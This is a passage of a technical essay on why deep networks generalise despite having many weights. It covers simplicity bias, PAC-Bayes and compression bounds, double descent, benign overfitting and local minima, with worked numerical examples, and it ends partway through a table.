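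Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random weights produce each function in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings, and some functions appeared again and again. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × 128 ln 2). Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can only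 confirm the top ten orders or so, and the rest is extrapolation.

The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is related to the methods that compress computer files. It is low when the string of 128 answers repeats itself, as it does for a function that always answers 0, and high when the string looks random. Their theoretical bound is

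P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased, only that any bias must favour simple functions. Two other kinds of measure gave similar results. One was the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and the other was how readily its answer changes when an input changes.

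Because nobody can list all possible images, they used the critical sample ratio for image data, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. They gave a four-layer convolutional network random weights 250 times and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labellings with a higher estimated probability had a lower ratio, which is the same pattern as before, though the measure is cruder and the probabilities are approximate.

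### How strong the bias has to be

Most functions that fit the data generalise poorly. Suppose the training set has 64 of the 128 inputs in the yes-or-no problem. There are 2^64 functions that fit it, one for each way of answering the other 64 inputs, and a function picked uniformly from among them will on average be right on half of those inputs. The volume hypothesis can therefore only be true of weight settings, and only if the functions that generalise take up more volume in weight space than all the others that fit the data.

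In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) worked out how strong the bias towards simple functions is. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce each level of complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, such as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20, so a random network would almost always be complex.

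The researchers tested this by varying the strength of the bias towards simple functions. In networks with tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1, larger random weights make the output more erratic and weaken this bias. The researchers drew weights with a standard deviation of 1 or 8, trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs from 1,000 starting points, and tested it on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias generalised much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but that wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

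This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias deliberately. But the result is confounded, because the standard deviation also set the starting weights for SGD, and larger starting weights can harm generalisation for reasons to do with training. Mingard and colleagues partly answered this with a prediction that involves no training. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this by the probability that random weights give the function, and grouped functions by complexity, to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The predictions agreed well with the functions an SGD variant found.

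Fully connected tanh networks also predicted worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the standard deviation grew, but the researchers couldn't calculate the same predictions for problems of that size.

### A guarantee for guess-and-check

For guess-and-check, we can state precisely how simplicity bias leads to good predictions. Let p be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the target function, which gives the right answer for every input. Suppose the N training examples are independent and correctly labelled, and call a network bad if its error rate is above ε.

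A network that computes the target fits every possible training set, so a random draw fits the data with probability at least p. A bad network gets all N examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Averaged over training sets, the probability that a random draw is bad but fits anyway is therefore also at most e^(−εN). Guess-and-check returns a random draw from among those that fit, so its chance of returning a bad network is at most e^(−εN)/p. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

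ε = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

If p = 2^(−100), N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, then ln(1/p) is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the error rate is at most 72.3/1,000, or about 7%, with 95% probability. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. For the same p and N, the chance of returning a network with an error rate above 20% is below 10^(−56). Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a slightly looser version, which gives 8.0% here.

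Their proof treats guess-and-check as choosing from a list of networks drawn without using the data. If p is the probability that a random draw fits the data, the procedure is likely to stop within roughly 1/p draws, so the list has about 1/p networks. This is the description-length argument again, with p = 2^(−100) in place of a 100-bit description. Berchenko analysed an equivalent procedure. Guess-and-check is not a practical way to train, since this example would need about 10^30 draws.

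The guarantee is also consistent with the random-label experiment. If coin flips assign each input to one of two classes, the average probability of matching the training labels is 2^(−N), so the formula gives an error bound of at least ln 2, or 69%, which is worse than the 50% error of guessing.

### How large is p?

The formula is useful only if p isn't far smaller than e^(−N). Buzaglo and colleagues bound p when a small network, the teacher, computes the target. A larger network can copy the teacher with a few of its hidden units and switch off the others by setting their outgoing weights to zero. The incoming weights of the switched-off units can then take any values, so many weight settings compute the same function.

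Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, which gives it about ten million weights, and each weight takes one of 16 values. If a teacher with two hidden units computes the target, only 12,000 of the network's weights need particular values: 2,000 on the inputs to the copied units and 10,000 on the outputs of the hidden layer. So p is at least 16^(−12,000), and ln(1/p) is at most about 33,300. The formula then guarantees an error rate below 5% with about 665,000 examples. That is about a fifteenth of the number of weights, but still a lot of data for a teacher with about 2,000 weights, mostly because the extra units' output weights must all be set to zero.

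The proof needs weights that take a limited set of values, because with continuous weights the exact copies usually have zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026) removed this restriction in *Deep lifts* for deep ReLU networks with weights between −M and M. They showed that networks near a copy behave almost like it, and that there are enough of them to outweigh the bad fits. Apart from constants and logarithms, their error bound is wdWD/N, where w and d are the width and depth of the teacher and W and D are those of the full network. For a teacher 10 wide and 3 deep inside a network 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the bound is informative only with more than 300,000 examples. They also allow for wrong labels, but the bound is then at least about W times the share of wrong labels, so at a width of 1,000 it is uninformative once 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

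Nobody knows whether a small teacher exists for real images. Valle Pérez and colleagues avoided this question by using a related bound that replaces p with the probability that random weights fit the training labels, which they could estimate. They divided the ten classes into two groups and used 10,000 training images. For a convolutional network, the bound on the error was 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, while the actual errors were 2.3% and 32.0%.

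These bounds imply that the chance of random weights fitting the labels was about 10^(−620) for MNIST and 10^(−2,880) for CIFAR-10. For coin-flip labels it would average 10^(−3,010). By this measure the network is strongly biased towards MNIST's true labels over random ones but only modestly biased towards CIFAR-10's, and the CIFAR-10 bound is barely better than guessing. The bound applies to trained networks only if SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. The researchers tested this only on the yes-or-no problem, where they used Adam and another SGD variant because plain SGD didn't reach zero error.

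### Volume depends on the distribution of weights

Weight space has infinite volume, so "most of the volume" is undefined until one chooses a probability distribution over the weights. For example, in the network f(x) = abx, the region where ab is within 0.1 of 1 extends without end along the hyperbola ab = 1 and has infinite area. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no uniform distribution exists on a space of infinite volume, and in practice researchers choose a convenient distribution. Chiang and colleagues used a uniform distribution on a box from −1 to 1, and Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly used Gaussian weights for their bounds. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, limited the weights to a box that shrinks as the layers widen.

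Whether most solutions generalise can depend on the range allowed for the weights. The first section's model ax₁ + bx₂, trained on the single example (1, 1) with answer 1, fits whenever a + b = 1. Suppose the true weights are (½, ½), and count a solution as good if its prediction for the input (1, 0), which is a, is within ½ of the true answer. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, every solution is good. If they may lie between −100 and 100, a can be anything from −99 to 100, and only about 0.5% of the solutions are good.

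Classification with ReLU networks is less sensitive to the distribution of weights. Without biases, only the direction of each layer's weights affects the predicted class, so the size of the box they are drawn from makes no difference. Peleg and Hein also saw little change in their guess-and-check results when they replaced uniform weights with Gaussian ones. But in the tanh experiments, a wider distribution of weights weakened the simplicity bias even though the architecture stayed the same, so the volume hypothesis is a claim about an architecture together with a distribution of weights.

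### Good predictions depend on the target

The other objection is that the loss landscape doesn't determine which solutions predict well. If we keep the 64 training examples in the yes-or-no problem but reverse the right answer for each of the other 64 inputs, the training loss at every weight setting stays the same, and so do the basins and their volumes. But a network that was right on 90% of the unseen inputs is now right on 10% of them, so the networks that predicted well, whatever share of the volume they fill, now predict badly.

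Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". They treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, which one can define without mentioning test data. I think this is right, and it means the explanation depends on an empirical claim that the functions people want networks to learn are ones that random weights are likely to produce.

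Huang and colleagues built a case where that claim is false. They arranged red and blue points in rings, so that a circle separates the two colours perfectly. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, training found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the circle had to pass so close to many points that small changes to the weights would misclassify them. Training instead found convoluted boundaries that picked out individual red points. The circle was still a solution, and simple to describe, but it took up little volume in weight space.

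A function with a short description is therefore not always easy for a network to learn, and a measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity can't fully predict which functions are. Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which measure best captures the regularities of real data. The amount of data also matters. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that good minima that are small with little training data become relatively large with more.

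## The view that classical learning theory already suffices

The guarantee for guess-and-check doesn't depend on the number of weights, and the argument behind it is decades old. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory of this kind already covers overparametrised networks. On this view, a model's complexity should be judged by which of the solutions that fit the data the model favours, and deep learning seemed mysterious because people instead counted the weights or asked what else the model could have fitted.

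Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial of degree 150. Adding a penalty Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² to the training loss, with γ > 1, penalises higher powers of x more heavily. On points that lie along a straight line, the fitted model uses almost only the constant and linear terms. On pure noise, it still fits every point by using the high powers. Wilson calls this kind of preference for lower powers a soft inductive bias. He also compared three polynomials, and a penalised one of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, for every training set size and target he tried.

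Wilson also repeated the mixed version of the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It fitted CIFAR-10 without training errors even after he altered some of the labels, and its test accuracy fell steadily as he altered more. So neural networks aren't the only models that can fit noise and still predict fairly well. But the polynomial, unlike a plain network, has an explicit penalty, so Wilson still needs evidence that trained networks are simple in some measurable sense.

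### The description-length bound

Suppose we fix a code for networks before seeing any data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. If network h takes C(h) bits, the sum of 2^(−C(h)) over all networks is then at most 1. For a single network chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than t to e^(−2Nt²). We allow network h to fail with probability δ·2^(−C(h)), so the probability that any network fails is at most δ. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

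gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

With C = 10,000 bits, N = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, C ln 2 is 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Dividing their sum by 2N = 100,000 gives 0.069, and the square root is 0.26. A network with no training errors would have a true error rate of at most 26%, with 95% confidence. (An ordinary file needs a marker for where it ends, which adds about 2 ln C, or 18, to the numerator and leaves the result at 0.26.) When the training error is zero, the argument used for guess-and-check gives a better bound, (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N, which is 14% here.

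The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, but 10,000 bits is only 1.25 kilobytes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 weights, which take about 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. The square-root bound is then about 19, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the network can be described in fewer than about 144,000 bits, or 0.09 bits per weight.

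The bound is also vacuous, as it should be, for networks that fit random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and networks with short codes can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Fitting random labels therefore almost always takes about 166,000 bits, which pushes the bound above 1. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* proves in its supplement that a model can't both be compressible and fit random labels.

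### How tight the bounds are

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single network with a probability distribution Q over weights. The prior P is another distribution over weights, chosen before seeing the data, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces the term C ln 2. If P is uniform over all the allowed weights and Q is uniform over Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box, the divergence is ln 2 times the number of bits needed to describe the box. A wide region of good solutions takes few bits to describe because any network in it will do, so the weights need not be specified precisely.

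Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used PAC-Bayes to get the first meaningful generalisation bounds for networks with far more weights than examples. They trained networks by SGD to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, then gave every weight its own Gaussian noise and minimised the bound itself by gradient descent. For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence from the prior was about 7,400 bits, and the bound on the noisy network's error was 16.1%, compared with a measured error of 3.4%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. On random labels the bound was 135%, which is correctly vacuous because a network cannot generalise from random labels.

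Harder datasets needed better compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first such guarantees at a practical scale but described them as "far from tight". It estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved. By the formula above, 30 KiB and 1.28 million examples give a gap of 0.26, so the bound on test error would be 36%, compared with a measured 30%.

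Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made compression part of training. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where P here is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. They trained only w, rounding its entries to a few allowed values. The matrix adds no bits to the compressed network because it doesn't depend on the data. With 5,000 numbers at two bits each, for example, the whole network would take about 10,000 bits. Their upper bound on CIFAR-10 test error was 58.2%, against 90% for guessing.

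Lotfi and colleagues also got a bound of 16.6%, which Wilson quotes as evidence of tightness, by fitting the prior to part of the training data and computing the bound on the rest. They showed that testing the fitted prior on the remaining examples gave guarantees about as good, and concluded that such bounds explain no more than the prior does. By that reasoning, their 58.2% bound is the better measure of how much of the generalisation on CIFAR-10 their compression explained.

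This matters for interpreting the newest results, most of which rely on examples that the certified model did not train on. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a simpler substitute model and add a bound on how often it disagrees with the real network on unlabelled examples. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train five extra networks, each on four fifths of the data. They label each image in the remaining fifth by a vote among the nearest training images, measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. The full network can be wrong only if the vote is wrong, the vote disagrees with the extra network, or the extra network disagrees with the full one. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates of these three events were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Adding them and allowing for sampling error gives a bound of 12.4% on the full network's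 error.

| Source | Network and data | Bound on the error rate | Relies on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | One hidden layer, two-class MNIST | 16.1% (test error 3.4%) | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed network, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues | The same, with a prior fitted to data | 16.6% | Yes |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% (test error 5.8%) | Yes |
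| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% (test error 4.3%) | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 44.6% (test error 19.4%) | Yes |

An ordinary test set gives a tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. Dziugaite and Roy note that 10,000 test images guarantee an error rate within half a percentage point of the measured one. A bound is therefore useful here only if it also links good prediction to some property of the solution, as the description-length bounds do.

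### Language models

The strongest evidence that training finds compressible solutions in language models comes from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They train a "teacher" model on real text and a "student" on text that the student generates. At each step, the sender and the receiver use a shared random seed to produce the same list of candidate batches from the student. The sender picks one so that its choices follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its position in the list. This takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero once the two models agree. The receiver trains on the chosen batch and ends up with an exact copy of the student.

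The length of this code depends on how much the student learned, not on how many weights it has. When Qiu and colleagues held the loss fixed and made the models about a hundred times larger, the code got shorter. This directly supports Wilson's claim that bigger models can be simpler. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code took roughly 1 bit per weight, and less as the models grew.

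The resulting guarantees are still loose. The bound Qiu and colleagues use adds at least c ln V + √(2c) to the training loss, where V is the number of possible tokens and c is the code length per training token, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, c is 0.035, so with 50,000 possible tokens the penalty is at least 0.64 nats per token. At 4 bits per weight, which Finzi and colleagues achieved by rounding the weights, it would be about 2.0. The actual gap between training and test loss is close to zero when a model sees each text once. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour determines its training data.

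### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) drew wide attention to double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. As model size grows, test error falls, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. They showed this for random forests as well as neural networks, and Wilson traces the effect back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

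Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are N examples, each with K independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Least squares picks the best fit when K is below N, and the exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm when K is above it. On average, the noise adds σ²K/(N − K − 1) to the squared error on new data when K < N − 1, and σ²N/(K − N − 1) when K > N + 1.

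| Features K | Error added by noise, in units of σ² | Share of the signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

Near K = 100 there is essentially one way to fit the data, and fitting the noise that way usually takes huge weights. With more features there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly. It also spreads the signal thinly, keeping only the part of the true weights that lies in the span of the training inputs, on average a fraction N/K of their squared length. Adding equally strong features therefore removes the peak without giving a good model.

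Göring and colleagues located the peak in a real network by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 32 times the standard, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. The error of the nearest-neighbour vote fell steadily with width. The disagreement between the vote and the network rose near the width at which the network could just fit the data, then fell. In this experiment, at least, the hidden layers kept improving while the final layer got worse and then recovered.

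### When fitting noise does no harm

Fitting noisy labels exactly can be nearly harmless if the features have very unequal variances. Suppose there are again 100 examples, with one strong feature of variance 1 that carries the signal and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.0001 each. Each example's weak features form a vector of squared length about 1, and these vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. The model can therefore correct its prediction on each example separately, by adding a small multiple of that example's weak vector to the weights, with little effect on its predictions for the others.

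Correcting an error e in this way adds about e² to the squared length of the weights. The exact fit with the smallest weights therefore minimises w₁² + Σᵢ(yᵢ − w₁xᵢ)², where w₁ is the weight on the strong feature. This is ordinary regression with a mild weight penalty, which shrinks w₁ by only about 1%. The noise ends up in the weak weights, whose squared length is about 100σ². A new input's weak features are almost perpendicular to all the stored vectors, so the weak weights add only 0.0001 × 100σ² = 0.01σ² to the error. Misestimating w₁ adds about another 0.01σ². Fitting every noisy label therefore raises the error on new inputs by only about 2% of the noise variance.

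*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition for fitting noise without harm. It ranks the principal directions of the data from largest variance to smallest. Let s be the smallest number of leading directions one can set aside so that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times N times the largest of them. Let R be the effective number of remaining directions, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squares of their variances. The error added by noise is then at most a constant times σ²(s/N + N/R). The harm vanishes in the limit if s/N and N/R both go to zero, and if the total variance divided by the largest variance also becomes small compared with N, so that the signal survives.

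In the example, s is 1, R is 10,000 and the last ratio is 2/100. When all features are equally strong, the total variance divided by the largest variance is K, so the last requirement fails whenever K exceeds N. This is why the signal disappeared in the table. Benign overfitting therefore depends on both the data and the model, and having many weights is not enough to produce it.

### Targets built from small parts

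Short descriptions are only useful if the functions people want networks to learn have them. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), from Poggio's group, give a reason why they would. They argue in *Position* that deep networks succeed because real target functions are compositionally sparse, meaning they are made up of a modest number of parts that each use only a few inputs.

*Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* contains the two theorems behind the claim. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate, to within ε, every function with n inputs and m bounded derivatives. If the function is a binary tree of two-input parts, a deep network whose connections follow the same tree needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 units. The tree has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 parts, and each needs 0.1^(−1)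 = 10 units, so the deep network needs 70. For 16 inputs, the shallow network needs 100 million units and the deep network needs 150. These counts leave out constants, which may be large.

The saving carries over to the description-length bound. The deep network's 70 units have four weights each, which takes 8,960 bits at 32 bits per weight. With 50,000 examples, this bounds the generalisation gap at 0.25. The shallow network has 100,000 weights, or 3.2 million bits, and its bound is 4.7. The comparison assumes that someone has wired the deep network correctly in advance, which nobody can do for photographs. Convolutional networks do this partly, because each unit takes input from only a small patch.

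Danhofer and colleagues point to a 2023 result by Xu and colleagues, who proved tighter bounds for networks with sparse connections. Suppose a layer has 1,024 units, each with incoming weights of length 1. The weight matrix then has length √1,024 = 32, and standard norm-based bounds multiply these lengths across layers. When each unit has only a few connections, the bound can instead use the length of a single unit's weights, multiplied by a smaller factor that depends on the number of connections. The improvement comes from the sparse connections, so units don't need to share weights as they do in a convolution.

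Poggio (2025) argues in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A program that runs in polynomial time can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with at most three inputs, and a small group of units can imitate each gate. This makes the assumption of compositional sparsity easy to accept but weakens it as an explanation, because a property shared by nearly every efficiently computable function can't distinguish the ones that networks learn easily.

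The counts above also concern small networks. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to overparametrised ones by limiting the product of the layers' norms, K′, instead of the number of weights. It shows that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each part, not with the total number of inputs. For the eight-input tree, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 with K′ around 10^12, compared with about 3 × 10^22 for a function without the tree structure. But norm-based bounds on the generalisation gap grow roughly like K′/√N for N examples, so even the smaller figure would require more than 10^24 examples, and the theorem can't account for good predictions from 50,000 images.

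### Bounds that fail for the trained network

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a deeper problem in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). A uniform-convergence bound has to hold at once for every classifier that training might produce. They constructed cases in which the trained classifier predicts new data almost perfectly, yet every such bound is close to 1, even when it covers only the classifiers that training can reach.

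"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" gives the example of a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which determines the class, and a noise part spread over so many dimensions that the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Gradient descent forms the weights by adding up the training examples, including their noise. Suppose the signal contributes +4 to the score of the correct class, and a training example's own noise contributes another +32. The classifier gets a new example right with a score of about +4, because the new noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights. If the noise in every training example is reversed, the resulting sample is just as likely as the original, but each example scores 4 − 32 = −28 and the classifier gets all of them wrong. A bound that holds for this classifier on nearly every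 sample therefore has to allow a gap of almost 1 between its error on the sample and its error on new data.

Description-length bounds have the same problem. The same derivation limits the gap between training and test error in both directions, so a classifier with a short code could not be wrong on an entire typical sample and right almost everywhere else. This classifier therefore needs at least about 2.9 bits per training example. Yet deleting the noise from its weights leaves a much simpler classifier nearby, which scores +4 on every input and has a short description.

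In practice, the bounds have the same limitation. The guarantees that use no held-out data apply to substitutes for the network that SGD produces, such as Dziugaite and Roy's noisy network or Qiu's student. Lotfi and colleagues' guarantee applies to a network they had trained to be compressible. If a substitute predicts almost as well as the original, the bound helps explain the original's success, but one has to establish that similarity separately.

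### Why training would find the simple solution

A network that fits the training data and has a short description is guaranteed to predict well, but this doesn't imply that training will choose such a network over others that fit equally well. Göring and colleagues showed that a different training objective can easily lead to a network that generalises poorly. They trained six-layer networks on SVHN with an extra penalty that pushed apart the hidden representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing, even though the architecture and data still allowed a good solution.

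Wilson's answer is the volume hypothesis, which holds that only an actively adversarial optimiser would miss the good solutions. The explanation then depends on the simplicity bias of random networks rather than on learning theory. He considers it an open question why larger models tend towards simpler solutions. Classical learning theory therefore explains how a network with millions of weights can generalise, but it needs one of the other accounts to explain why trained networks usually do.

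Compositional sparsity has the same gap. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich and colleagues implying that, if standard cryptography is secure, no efficient method can learn every function computed by small circuits from input-output examples. Some structured families are easier to learn, including "staircase" functions, in which simple terms lead step by step to more complex ones. Training data that show the intermediate steps also help, because a model can then learn each small part separately. Danhofer and colleagues suggest this is one reason language models benefit from text that sets out a chain of reasoning.

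## Whether bad local minima block training

All four explanations assume that training reaches a zero-loss solution, which is far from obvious on a surface with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Poggio and Liao found that full-batch gradient descent always reached zero training error, given small enough steps and enough time, and concluded that it met no bad local minima on the way. The runs do not show whether overparametrised networks have no spurious minima (local minima that are not global) or have some that training rarely reaches.

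### The spin-glass analogy

A ReLU network's output is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path on which every ReLU is active contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, simplified this sum with some strong assumptions. They gave every path its own independent random input and the same probability of being active, whatever the input. They also assumed that a smaller set of Λ distinct weights, with a fixed average square, appears evenly across the paths. With three layers of weights, the loss then becomes, apart from constants,

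L(w) = (1/Λ) Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ

where the X values are independent standard normal numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, and mathematicians had already counted its critical points.

In this model, when Λ is large, there are many local minima, but nearly all of them lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum and so are almost as good. For three layers the band runs from about −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ. With Λ = 1,000, that is −1,657 to −1,633, whereas a random weight setting has a loss of roughly 0, give or take 32. Critical points above the band are saddles with many downward directions.

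Choromanska and colleagues tested the analogy by training 1,000 networks with one hidden layer on scaled-down MNIST images. Test loss varied less among wider networks, consistent with the analogy. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. They took this as a sign that finding the global minimum helps little with prediction.

But the analogy is weak evidence about real networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the simplified loss doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value whatever the network is supposed to learn. The simplified loss also omits the ReLUs. If the analogy held, descent would get stuck in the band, since reaching the global minimum from there would take exponentially long, but overparametrised networks routinely fit all their training data.

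### Linear networks

Kawaguchi proved a stronger result with weaker assumptions, but for networks without activation functions. With the squared loss, every local minimum of such a network is global and every other critical point is a saddle, for any depth and any layer widths. The theorem requires, among other conditions on the data, that the inputs and input-output correlations have full rank. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) reduced the conditions on the data to one, that no input variable is a linear combination of the others across the training set.

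That condition requires at least as many examples as input variables, and it means that only one linear function fits the data best. All the global minima compute that function, unless a hidden layer is too narrow to represent it. The theorem therefore does not cover the choice between zero-loss solutions that predict differently.

Depth can still slow training, because with two or more hidden layers some saddles have no direction of negative curvature. The network f(x) = abcx, trained on x = 1 with target 1, has the loss (abc − 1)². At the origin all its second derivatives are zero, yet along a = b = c = t the loss is (1 − t³)², which falls as t increases from 0 to 1. If all three weights start at 0.001, they take a training time (step size times number of steps) of about 500 to reach 0.5. The two-weight network f(x) = abx takes about 3, because its saddle at the origin has a direction of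 negative curvature.

Weight decay can turn such a saddle into a spurious minimum. Adding 0.01(a² + b² + c²) to the three-weight loss makes the origin a local minimum, because at a small distance t from it the penalty rises like t² while the fit improves only like t³. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) gives a formula by which the origin is the global minimum only for target values below about 0.063, and here the target is 1. But the trap is tiny. If the three weights start equal and above 0.01, descent escapes, and the barrier along that line is only a millionth high.

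Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming, as Choromanska and colleagues had, that each path is active at random and independently of the input. Averaging over that randomness leaves a linear network. In a real ReLU network, the input determines which paths are active, which makes the network nonlinear, so the assumption removes the hard part of the problem.

### Very wide networks

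Proofs for very wide networks keep the ReLUs. Let eᵢ be the error on example i, and let G be the N-by-N matrix whose entries are the products ∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ of the output gradients. With very small steps on the squared loss, the errors change at the rate

deᵢ/dt = −(2/N) Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ eⱼ

If the smallest eigenvalue of G stays above some λ > 0 throughout training, the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4λt/N), so training cannot get stuck at a spurious minimum. In the network abx with x = 1, G is the single number a² + b², which is zero only at the saddle at the origin.

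In a wide network, G changes little during training. Suppose the output is 1/√m times a sum over m hidden units. To change the output by a fixed amount, each unit's weights need to move by only about 1/√m, or about 0.001 with a million units. If G is safely invertible at the random start, it stays so until the loss is close to zero. Du and colleagues (2019) used this argument to prove convergence from random starting weights. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) cites their result for sufficiently wide networks. *Fit without fear* also credits overparametrisation with helping gradient descent reach global minima on highly non-convex surfaces.

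Other proofs show that the landscape becomes almost convex as the width goes to infinity. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, object that such limits give little guidance on how wide a real network must be.

### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that spurious minima exist in small two-layer ReLU networks. In their setup, a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" network of the same kind, whose hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors. The loss is the expected risk, averaged over all possible Gaussian inputs, rather than a training loss. They used gradient descent to find a candidate point, then gave a computer-assisted proof that a true local minimum lies within a small ball around it.

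Huang and colleagues describe these minima exactly. They track only the overlaps between the weight vectors of the student and the teacher, which are enough to determine the loss and its gradient flow. The spurious minima fall into families according to how many student units point away from the teacher unit they should match. The other units compensate for the reversed ones, which cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the reversed units round.

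The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended when the teacher had 17 hidden units.

| Student units | Global minimum | One reversed unit | Two | Three | Four |
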